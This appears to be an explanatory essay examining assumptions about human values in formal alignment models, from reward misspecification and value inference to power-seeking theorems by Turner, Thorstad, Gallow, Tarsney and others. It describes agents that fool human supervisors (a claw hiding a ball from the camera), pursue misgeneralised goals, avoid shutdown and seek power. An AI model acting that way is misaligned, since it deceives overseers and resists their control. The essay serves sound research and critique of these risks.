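# Hidden assumptions about human values in formal models of AI alignment

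## The parts of a formal alignment model

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. Much of the research is experimental, but some researchers take a mathematical approach. They describe an artificial agent, a person and the world around them in a few symbols, and then prove how the agent will behave. Some of the results are alarming, such as theorems showing that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown in certain environments. Others are reassuring, such as a proof that a robot unsure of its owner's wishes will let the owner switch it off.

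Every proof in a formal alignment model starts from premises, some of which concern human values. For example, a proof may assume that a single function can represent what a person wants, that the person's choices reveal those wants, or that the person can recognise a bad outcome. Ensuring that these premises hold in practice is often harder than proving the conclusion. The general problem of stating what people want in a form a machine can optimise is called value specification. A model can be rigorous and still make no progress on this problem if its premises assume that someone has already solved it.

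### A robot, a mug and a sum of rewards

A household robot has one job, to put a mug its owner left in the living room into the kitchen cupboard. Most alignment models would describe this situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. It has states (the mug is on the table, in the hallway, at the kitchen door, in the cupboard, or in pieces) and actions (carry it fast, carry it slowly, wait). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and they depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. In this example, a fast carry takes one step and ends with the mug in the cupboard nine times in ten and in pieces one time in ten, while a slow carry takes three steps and never fails. The MDP also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to accumulate this reward. The robot's designer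 assigns 10 for getting the mug into the cupboard, −20 for breaking it and 0 for everything else.

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. The fast carry yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 on average. The slow carry yields 10 for certain, but two steps later. Most models shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The robot chooses the slow carry if γ = 0.9, which makes it worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, but chooses the fast one if γ = 0.8, because the slow carry is then worth only 6.4.

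The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting keeps the sum finite when the process never ends and favours reaching a goal sooner. Discounting also amounts to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction will end at the next step. A small change in the discount factor here puts the mug at risk, even though discount factors can look like a technical convenience.

This calculation is an example of expected utility maximisation. A utility function assigns a number to each whole outcome, here an entire history of the robot and the mug, and the agent picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. A reward function builds up the number step by step. If the designer changes the reward for a broken mug to −5, the fast carry is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 and beats the slow one even at γ = 0.9. The robot is fully rational by the model's standard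 under either penalty, and nothing in the MDP determines whether the penalty should be 5 or 20.

### What the robot cannot see

The robot's camera shows the mug but not whether there is coffee in it. A partially observed MDP, or POMDP, models this by separating the true state from the agent's observations, which depend probabilistically on the state. The agent acts on a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state based on everything the agent has observed and done. It may do better by looking or asking before it acts, purely to gain information. Alignment theorists also use this approach to model the owner's reward function as something the robot cannot observe.

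The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. After each observation, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the robot considers two possible owners, a tidy one who wants the table clear and a relaxed one who doesn't mind mugs left on it, and gives each a prior of one half. To learn from the owner's behaviour, it also needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on their preferences. In this example, it assumes that a tidy owner clears her mug on 80% of evenings and a relaxed owner on 30%. If the owner leaves the mug out one evening, the tidy hypothesis has weight 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the relaxed one 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the probability of a tidy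 owner falls from 50% to 0.10/0.45, or about 22%.

### Four tasks under one name

"Getting the values right" can mean at least four things. One is writing down the objective. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, that this is easy in chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. A player protects the queen only as a means to winning, so the objective needs no separate reward for keeping it. No comparable list of rewards exists for a household, and anything the designer writes will be a proxy objective, which the agent optimises in place of the true objective.

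Another task is to infer the objective from what people do, as the robot does with the evenings. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning when the output is a reward function.

Another task is getting a trained system to hold the objective its designers chose. Engineers adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than installing a goal directly, and the behaviour may score well for the wrong reason. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a toy environment in which agents earned reward for opening boxes, and each box required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so picking up every key made sense. When the experimenters made keys outnumber boxes, the agent kept competently collecting keys, most of which no longer opened anything, even though the reward had correctly been for opening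 boxes.

Finally, a designer can rely on a human to judge outcomes. Letting a human decide whether a proposed action goes ahead is deference, and it works as well as the human's judgement does. Ngo and colleagues also recount a case in which human supervisors were training a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, and the supervisors rewarded it because this looked like a grasp. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it would be enough to rule out such failures if overseers knew everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and always endorsed outputs correctly. The paper proposes approaching that standard by having the AI system help show the overseer the reasons for and against an output.

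Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), objects to separating the writing of an objective from the instilling of it, in an essay summarised in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023). The plan he criticises is to capture what we want in a formula, train a system on the formula and get the system to care about nothing else. He argues that every step contains a needless difficulty or assumption. His objection may be right as advice to engineers, but the division still helps in reading formal models because many of them follow this plan.

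It helps because a model can solve one of the tasks by assuming another is already solved. In the mug example, the designer cannot decide whether the penalty for a breakage should be −5 or −20, so she has the robot infer it from the owner's behaviour. She no longer has to choose the penalty, but she does have to choose the numbers in the human model, like the 80% and 30% above. So she drops inference and has the robot ask permission before every fast carry. The robot then needs no penalty, provided the owner knows that fast carries break one mug in ten. An owner who believes the robot never slips will approve every time. If the designer then trains a network on a more careful owner's approvals, to save the owner the trouble, the result depends on whether the network has learned the owner's concern for the mug or something that merely correlated with it in training, such as the time of day.

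### Whether training delivers the objective

In most formal models, the agent maximises its reward function by definition. For real systems, it is an empirical assumption that training produces a system that satisfies its specified objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025) call this the objective satisfaction assumption in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. Stated exactly, it requires the trained system to be optimal among all possible functions, scored over the full range of situations it will meet after release.

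Maier and colleagues split the shortfall from that optimum into three parts, none of which can be negative. Approximation error is the gap between the best possible function and the best one the chosen architecture can represent. Estimation error comes from training on a finite sample. Optimisation error comes from the training algorithm stopping short of the best fit to that sample. The assumption holds only if all three are zero, and in practice none of them is. The robot's network may be too small, its training data may contain no glass mugs, and its engineers may have stopped training early because they ran out of money.

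All this is standard statistics, and it refutes the assumption of zero error. But zero error is a strict standard, and a robot that falls slightly short of it may put mugs away for years without incident. How much a shortfall matters depends on where it arises. Estimation error deserves the most attention because it changes the objective that training works on. The key-collecting agent, for example, did well on the situations it had seen. Maier and colleagues argue that hard optimisation could plausibly turn such gaps into serious failures by default. Their argument depends on how extreme the gaps between the proxy and the true goal can get, which they concede nobody can establish in advance. They also distinguish a second gap, between what the designer wanted and what the designer managed to write, which would remain even if a system satisfied its objective perfectly.

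### Inference with unlimited data

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined whether inference from behaviour could close that second gap, given enough data. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, we have unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He judged this problem wide open.

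Christiano argues that if the aim is to match an expert, more accurate prediction is always better, but even a perfectly accurate model gives only perfect imitation. To do better than the person, a system has to separate the mistakes in the person's behaviour from the rest and discard them. The model of mistakes therefore determines what counts as the person's values, and he calls it "the main affair". Predictive accuracy cannot select that model, because behaviour alone does not reveal which part of it is error. The complete table for the mug's owner would list every evening on which she will leave the mug out, and her answer to every question about why. It would not settle whether leaving it out is a lapse or a preference, since her answers are behaviour too and may be mistaken.

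This is a challenge, not an impossibility proof. Christiano accepts that in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, people are close enough to rational that a simple error model is adequate. He doubts that such a model will be adequate for designing a city or running a company. One commenter on his post suggested that when a preference is unclear, the system could preserve the person's capacity to act and accept a worse result. That avoids some of the inference, but it requires writing a rule about what matters by hand. The underlying disagreement is about whether there is always a fact about what someone wants. Christiano thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly posed than to answer it.

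### Three questions and two kinds of error

The robot's case suggests three questions about any formal model of alignment. What does the model assume about human values? Which of its conclusions depend on that assumption? And how much of each conclusion still holds when the agent relies only on learned preferences, which are an imperfect estimate of what people want, fitted to their choices, ratings or instructions?

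The conclusion "carry the mug slowly" depends only in part on the model's assumed penalty of 20 for a breakage. With γ = 0.9, the slow carry is better whenever the penalty exceeds 9. A robot that estimates the penalty from its owner's reactions can therefore underestimate it by just over half and still make the right choice.

Whether the robot's estimate stays above 9 depends on the kind of error in the owner's reactions. If the error is random, so that her reactions scatter around the true cost, some days 14 and some days 26, their average approaches 20 as they accumulate. But if the owner is polite and shows only a quarter of her annoyance, while the robot takes her reactions at face value, ten thousand reactions will average about 5, and the robot will confidently run with the mug. This second problem is called misspecification. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson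 (2026) defines a model as misspecified when no setting of its parameters generates data the way the world does. He notes that more data reduces the influence of a bad prior but generally cannot fix a misspecified model.

The mug example illustrates both points. Suppose the owner prefers to be tidy but is so worn out by her job that she leaves the mug on six evenings in ten. The robot's model includes only a tidy owner who leaves it on two evenings in ten and a relaxed owner who leaves it on seven. From even odds, the robot favours the relaxed owner by about 36 to 1 after ten typical evenings and about 48,000 to 1 after thirty. Starting the robot off 90% sure that the owner is tidy only delays the error, since the odds still favour the relaxed owner by about 4 to 1 after ten evenings and over 5,000 to 1 after thirty. If she actually left the mug on two evenings in ten, as the model's tidy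 owner does, ten typical evenings would favour the tidy owner by about 200 to 1.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the general result behind this example for a finite list of hypotheses. Under mild conditions, the probability concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, even when the truth is not on the list. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the data the world really produces, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the hypothesis's probability. In the example, the probability therefore concentrates on the hypothesis that best predicts mugs on tables, even if that hypothesis is the worst available account of what the owner wants.

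Steinhardt and Evans simulated a more lifelike case, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. One inference program modeled her as choosing optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A second program allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the immediate present extra weight, and never assigned such a high probability. When Alice finished the task, the first program's estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because its model could account for her behavior only as a large amount of noise.

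How much a wrong human model distorts the inferred reward is less settled. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) contains a similar worst case, but also a proof that under added assumptions the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. In its experiments, more accurate human models led to more accurate rewards. The two findings are compatible because the proportional limit is proven only under the added assumptions, so it matters whether those assumptions hold in practice.

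Some wrong models do no harm. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies robots that misjudge which options a person had. For example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap packet, and a robot concludes that she likes flashy packaging. When a simulated person demonstrated routes across a grid with patches of lava, the median loss from such mistakes was zero, because the robot's best route usually stayed the same. The average loss was large in one class of cases, where the person's options excluded the best route and included some that the robot had not considered. The route she chose could then be the worst of those the robot believed she had. In one such case, she took the least bad path open to her, and the robot inferred that she was seeking out lava.

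## Power-seeking theorems for optimal agents

Misreading what people want would matter less if almost every objective led an agent to behave in the same way, and perhaps every objective does to a limited extent. A robot built to tidy a kitchen and a robot built to compute the next digit of π share no values, but neither can finish its work if someone switches it off. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would therefore try to preserve themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means serve so many different ends that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

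The thesis appeals to theorists because proving it would seem to require no account of human values. With such a proof, someone could predict that an agent will resist shutdown while knowing nothing about its goals. The existing proofs don't describe human values, but each needs something in their place, usually a rule for counting or weighting the goals an agent might have.

### An early model with regions and resources

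Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. An agent uses resources in each region and may get more back. Its utility is the sum of separate utilities for the regions, and it picks the feasible strategy with the highest total. They call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it uses up nothing permanently and at some point yields extra resources. Solar panels that eventually produce more energy than it took to make them would be an example.

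Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, so that nothing that happens there changes its utility. If it can gain net resources by acting there, and those resources would raise its utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. An agent that does care about the region will also take its resources if the gain elsewhere is large enough. For example, if the region's best and worst states differ by 10 units of utility, the agent will take the region's resources whenever doing so raises its utility elsewhere by more than 10. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that powerful agents will not leave humans alone unless the agents value the region where humans live, and perhaps not even then.

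Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) describe their mathematics as easy, and their result depends on how much the agent values the human region. In their worked example, each region contains bits, and the agent maximises a count of the ones, weighted by region. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that these weights come from outside the model. Designers would presumably set them and could make the human region's weight large, he argues, and the agent would then move resources into that region instead of out of it.

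He is right about the direction of flow, but a large weight only determines how much the agent cares about the region. The agent would still burn some of the region's bits for energy and turn as many of the others as it could into ones, whether or not the inhabitants had any use for ones. Choosing what to count is the hard part of value specification, and this model assumes that someone has made that choice before the proof begins.

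### Options without rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replace regions and resources with a more general setting, the rewardless MDP (an MDP without its reward function). They then work out which behaviour would be optimal under many different reward functions.

A robot in a small house illustrates the method. It starts in the hall, where it can switch itself off or go through a door to a landing that leads to a kitchen and a study. Once it is off, in the kitchen, or in the study, it remains in that state forever.

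A state visit distribution records how much time a policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted the same way as later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a robot that switches itself off spends 1 unit in the hall and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 units off. A robot that heads for the kitchen spends 1 unit in the hall, 0.9 on the landing and 8.1 in the kitchen. A policy's value is the time spent in each state multiplied by that state's reward, summed over all states. This calculation separates two things that an ordinary MDP mixes together: the visit distribution, which depends only on the environment and the policy, and the rewards, which contain all the information about what anyone wants.

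The set of visit distributions available from a state formally represents the agent's options there. The landing has two, one for each room, and the off state has one.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by drawing reward functions from some probability distribution, finding the best value the agent could achieve under each, and averaging:

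POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front rescales the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

If every state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a POWER of 1/2, because the robot gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. The landing has a POWER of 2/3, because the robot can pick the better of two rooms and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. Turner and colleagues report the same two values in their own example, for a dead end and for a state with two lasting options. A third state in that example falls in between, with a POWER of about 0.59 at γ =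 0.9. From it, the agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring state, but it cannot remain in the neighbouring state, so it can collect a high reward there only every other step.

### What "most" means

These numbers depend on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gives 1 to the off state and 0 to everything else, the off state has the highest POWER in the house. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on choosing a particular distribution, so they used permutations.

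A permutation of a reward function keeps the same list of numbers but changes which states receive them. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permutations. In the theorems' sense, an action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative. The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions. A distribution's orbit comes from relabelling the states in the same way.

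The proof pairs reward functions with each other. If the robot maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, only its final state matters. When a reward function ranks the off state above both rooms, swapping the rewards of the off state and the kitchen gives the kitchen the highest reward, so the robot should go through the door. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour switching off cannot outnumber those that favour the door. They can be fewer, because reward functions that rank the study highest favour the door both before and after the swap.

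Turner and colleagues prove two main results about optimal actions. One concerns keeping options open and holds at every discount factor. If the visit distributions available after one action contain a relabelled copy of those available after another, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. The result also requires that the agent has no other way to reach the states involved. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that exact copies are hard to find. Even the small house contains no such copy, since the robot needs one step to reach the off state and two to reach a room.

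The other result concerns average reward, which ignores such delays. Suppose an agent can reach several states in which it could remain for ever. For any one of these states, most reward functions lead an agent that maximises average reward to end up somewhere else. The agent may pass through the state on the way, unless the state is terminal, meaning that the agent can never leave it. For most reward functions, the agent therefore never enters a given terminal state. Models often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and in those models the agent tends to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply the result to *Pac-Man* with its scoring removed. In one position, moving left means immediate death, while the other moves keep thousands of final situations within reach. Most reward functions over those situations make it better to stay alive, even though most of these functions are nothing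 like the game's own scoring.

A move that leads to a state with more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In a small counterexample, one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The first move is optimal with probability only 1/3, because the second leads more directly to two of the three end states.

Agents in this model tend to avoid shutdown even though they have no survival instinct. The tendency comes from the shape of the environment and the count over reward functions. The theorems are therefore a good answer to some researchers' suggestion that fears of power-seeking machines simply project human instincts onto them. How much the theorems predict about a real machine depends on whether the count resembles the way real machines get their goals.

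### Six ways to assign three rewards

Suppose the three end states in the house have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, in some order. The table shows the better first move for each of the six possible orders, and two ways of assigning probabilities to the orders.

| Off | Kitchen | Study | Better first move | Equal probabilities | Designers' probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off | 16.7% | 45% |
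| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off | 16.7% | 45% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Door | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Door | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Door | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Door | 16.7% | 2.5% |

Switching off is best in two assignments, and choosing the door is best in four. The full orbit also moves rewards onto the hall and the landing, but the proportions stay the same. Five distinct rewards can be assigned to five states in 120 ways, and the off state is the best end state in 40 of them.

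Suppose that the designers want a robot that switches itself off when its work is done, and that they usually succeed in building one. They put 90% of the probability on the two assignments that favour switching off and leave 10% for mistakes. With equal probabilities, the robot would go through the door two times in three. With the designers' probabilities, it switches itself off nine times in ten, even though the house and the robot's rationality are the same in both cases.

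The theorem still holds. The designers' probabilities form a distribution over reward functions, and relabelling the end states gives an orbit of three such distributions. The designers' own distribution puts 90% on reward functions where the off state is best, and the other two do the same for the kitchen and the study. Going through the door is the likely choice under those two, which are a majority of the orbit, as the theorem requires.

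Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition of "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, though people may in practice be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion, they write that without prior information one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions. But they note that there is prior information, since "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function", and that it may still be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

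Specifying human values may well be hard, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem holds equally for careful designers and for careless ones who put only 10% on the two assignments that favour switching off. The model doesn't include anyone trying to express a preference, any feedback from which an agent might learn one, or any measure of how often such attempts go wrong. Its conclusions are therefore compatible with value specification being either easy or nearly impossible.

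### Designer neutrality

Thorstad calls this feature designer neutrality and counts it among five challenges to power-seeking theorems. People want to know what will happen given the choices human designers will make, and a theorem that leaves those choices out can show at most that designers should exercise some judgement. He says that choosing a good reward function may be difficult, but that anyone who relies on that difficulty has to argue for it.

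He also examines what "most" could mean for the behaviour of an actual agent. An agent that is unsure of its reward function acts on its own probabilities, which already include all of its uncertainty, so it has no reason to give further weight to reward functions it might have had. The count of reward functions therefore matters only to an outside observer, and only if the designers or the environment could easily have given the agent permuted rewards, which Turner and colleagues do not argue.

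Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges the counting itself. It replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states where the robot can only count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favours entering it. In the house example, a Dreamland with three end states would contain the best of the five in 60% of assignments.

Either response to the example is a problem for the argument. If agents would go to Dreamland, engineers have an easy remedy for shutdown avoidance. If a sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them alike, then rewards depend on what the states contain, and counting reward functions no longer supports the argument. The second response seems right. It also shows that the count depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. Describing the off state as three states, according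 to which light is on, would change what "most" reward functions favour without changing anything the designers care about.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) develops the point with an everyday example. Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign those four values to the four outcomes. Helping her is best in only six of them, and a crime is best in the other three-quarters. Nobody would conclude that he was lucky to turn out harmless, because he did not acquire his values by random shuffling. Adding more crimes to the list would lower the share of permutations in which helping is best but leave his behaviour largely unchanged.

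The old lady's safety depends on whether errors in an agent's values are independent or shared across its options, and so does how much of the theorem applies to an agent with learned preferences. Suppose a robot learns its rewards from people's feedback, switching off really is best, and each room has a 1% chance of an error large enough to make the robot rank it above switching off. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one room outranks switching off is about 2% with two rooms and about 63% with 100. The number of options then matters a great deal, as instrumental convergence would suggest. If instead a single misunderstanding would affect every room alike, the chance stays at 1% however many rooms there are. Thorstad's own values are connected in this way, since whatever makes robbery repellent to him also makes blackmail repellent.

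He expects advanced AI systems to resemble him in this respect, citing as evidence language models' good grasp of moral judgements. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible reasons. An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system will do when it can act, but unlike the count over permutations, it is relevant to how designers convey their wishes to a machine.

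Thorstad also objects to the gap between avoiding shutdown and taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with discount factors near 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they do not prove this, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. By their definition, even an agent that wants only to benefit humanity seeks POWER when it puts itself in a better position to do so.

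### Random desires

One way to give the instrumental convergence thesis its best chance is to grant that designers have no influence over the agent's desires. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that no possible world is more likely than any other to please her, and that learning how much she likes one world provides no information about how much she likes another. He then works out which choices she would probably make if she were perfectly rational.

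In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds three biases when there are more acts or later decisions. One is that, if her desires are also assumed to be normally distributed, she leans towards acts that leave less to chance. An act that guarantees a particular world has the value she assigns to that world. An act that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds has the average of their values, which varies only half as much. When she chooses among several acts, the one she prefers usually has an extreme value, which an average seldom has.

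Sia also leans towards acts that leave her more choices later because, as with the robot's door, she compares one fixed outcome with the best of several. In many simple decisions she also leans towards keeping her present desires, because she can then pick whichever of two outcomes she now prefers, rather than leaving her future self to pick what the new desires favour.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. A game of Russian roulette shows how a preference for having choices can differ from a preference for survival. Sia can play safe, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More plans begin with pulling the trigger than with playing safe, so if Sia picks among complete plans, she will probably pull it, other things being equal.

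Gallow also distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to Sia from the claim that she will pursue it, since the first can be true when the second is false. Having a billion pounds would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes time and usually fails. Whether Sia will pursue power likewise depends on the drawbacks of pursuing it. A drawback is something she does not want, so even the claim that the drawbacks would be small is a claim about her desires.

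Gallow concludes that the thesis is mostly false, with some grains of truth, and that it does not make catastrophe the default result of building a superintelligence. His conclusion is more damaging than Thorstad's in one respect, because he finds little convergence even when he leaves out the designers, which is the omission Thorstad objects to.

### A qualified defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the critics have missed something. His agents maximise expected utility in decision trees, where their own choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. An agent's utility function is again drawn at random. The distribution does not depend on how the outcomes are named, rules out no range of utility functions in advance, and gives zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally.

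Power in this setting is the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. Suppose one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another offers, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the branch with the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get there. Survival roughly fits the pattern, since a surviving agent can usually imitate the effects of its own destruction by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it.

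Tarsney and Gallow reach different verdicts partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow thinks a real agent can care about the route it takes. An agent that loves calculating π might resent time spent seizing power, even if it could calculate more afterwards. If outcomes include the route, two branches never share an outcome, so neither can offer everything the other does. Tarsney also has a version that allows relabelling, much as Turner and colleagues do. That version still holds when outcomes include the route, but it shows only that a random agent is at least as likely to take the branch with more power.

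Tarsney himself proves a limit on what we can predict from power. In one example, an agent chooses between two branches that lead to the same four possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and three worth 1, prefers the first branch, where it can rule out the bad outcome and expect 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, prefers the second, where it can raise the probability of the good outcome and expect 1/2 instead of 1/3.

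Neither branch offers more power in a sense that predicts what both kinds of agent will choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict both choices without further information about the agents' goals. Most real choices resemble this one, because they open some possibilities and close others rather than only adding options.

The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected utility maximiser would want such power, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would sacrifice a lot of utility. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive in a world where one system could dominate than in one where many powerful agents hold each other in check. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent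 agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

An agent can have absolute power without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, so whether an AI system's power threatens people depends on its goals.

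Tarsney gives no argument that the goals of real AI agents will resemble random draws, and he allows that those goals may be benign. Thorstad finds the same gap in Turner and colleagues' model, which includes neither training nor value learning. Later theorems are meant to fill this gap by extending the argument to the policies and goals that training produces.

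## Power-seeking theorems for trained agents

The theorems so far describe perfect optimisers and don't model where their goals come from. Real systems make mistakes, and training shapes whatever goals they have. One later paper drops the requirement that the agent be optimal, and another models the agent's training and the goals it could still have afterwards.

### Decisions without optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) treats any method of making decisions as a function with an adjustable input, or parameter, which could be a reward function or just a single number. For each setting of the parameter, the method has a probability of choosing an outcome from set A and a probability of choosing one from set B. In the small house, A contains only the off state, and B contains the kitchen and the study.

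The method is retargetable from A to B if one fixed rearrangement of the parameter turns every setting that favours A into a setting that favours B. For a robot that seeks the highest reward, swapping the off state's reward with either the kitchen's or the study's is enough. If n rearrangements work, and no two of them ever lead to the same setting, each setting that favours A has n partners of its own that favour B. Every orbit therefore contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as favour A. In the house, n is 2, which matches the earlier count of four assignments to two.

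The proof does not require the robot to choose well. A robot that always heads for the end state with the lowest reward also goes through the door in four of the six assignments, because the off state has the lowest reward in only two. Turner and Tadepalli's examples include a method that picks an outcome at random and a learner that tries out actions, estimates their rewards and then sticks to the best one. Their counterexample is a method that picks the same outcome under every setting. Similarly, a robot that always switches itself off, whatever its reward function, is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

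This generality makes the result different from the instrumental convergence thesis, on which agents stay switched on because doing so helps them reach their goals. The theorem also covers a robot that has no goals and chooses at random, simply because the house has two rooms and one off state.

### Leaving the first room

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player moves through a temple full of traps, collecting keys and other items. The game is notoriously hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli use it to work out when training would produce an agent that leaves the first room.

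The argument begins with an idealised agent that maximises a reward based on the game screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the agent can reach more places, scores and combinations of items there. If there are 50 times as many screens outside as inside, at least 50 times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying.

They then consider real learning algorithms, with a reward that gives a fixed value to each kind of item the agent holds at the end. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to learn to leave the first room. It is not retargetable, because no choice of item values changes that. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword. If it still trains an agent that stays in the first room with the key, keys must be worth more than swords, and swapping the two values produces an agent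 that goes for the sword. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm built for thorough exploration, is probably even more retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli suspect that this pattern is general. A training method is useful if engineers can apply it to many different tasks, which also makes it retargetable. On this view, the trained agents of 2022 had an incentive to stay switched on against their designers' wishes, but they posed no danger because they could not learn the complicated behaviour required.

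The link between usefulness and retargetability is plausible, and today's language models fit it well, since a user can redirect one with a sentence. But we cannot infer from this link which goals people will give these systems. The theorem is now a count over the reward functions that engineers might use in training, and engineers choose those deliberately, so the objection about designer neutrality applies directly. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results do not prove anyone will build power-seeking AI, and they say the results are no cause for concern if, for example, the AI is aligned with human interests.

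The prediction also depends on what the parameter controls. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. Down is one of five moves, so if the parameter assigns rewards to moves, most settings favour one of the other four and the player dies. If the parameter assigns rewards to final outcomes, most settings favour the ladder, because almost every later outcome requires it. Turner and Tadepalli consider methods less worrying, but also less useful, if engineers can redirect them only at the level of moves.

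### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept that training shapes an agent's goals to reflect our preferences, so the goals are not a random draw from all possible reward functions. They assume that the agent learns some goal during training and that a reward function can represent it, though this need not be the reward function the trainers used.

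The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's behaviour was the best available in every state it visited during training. The video game CoinRun shows why the set usually contains more than one reward function. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted everything the agent did. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

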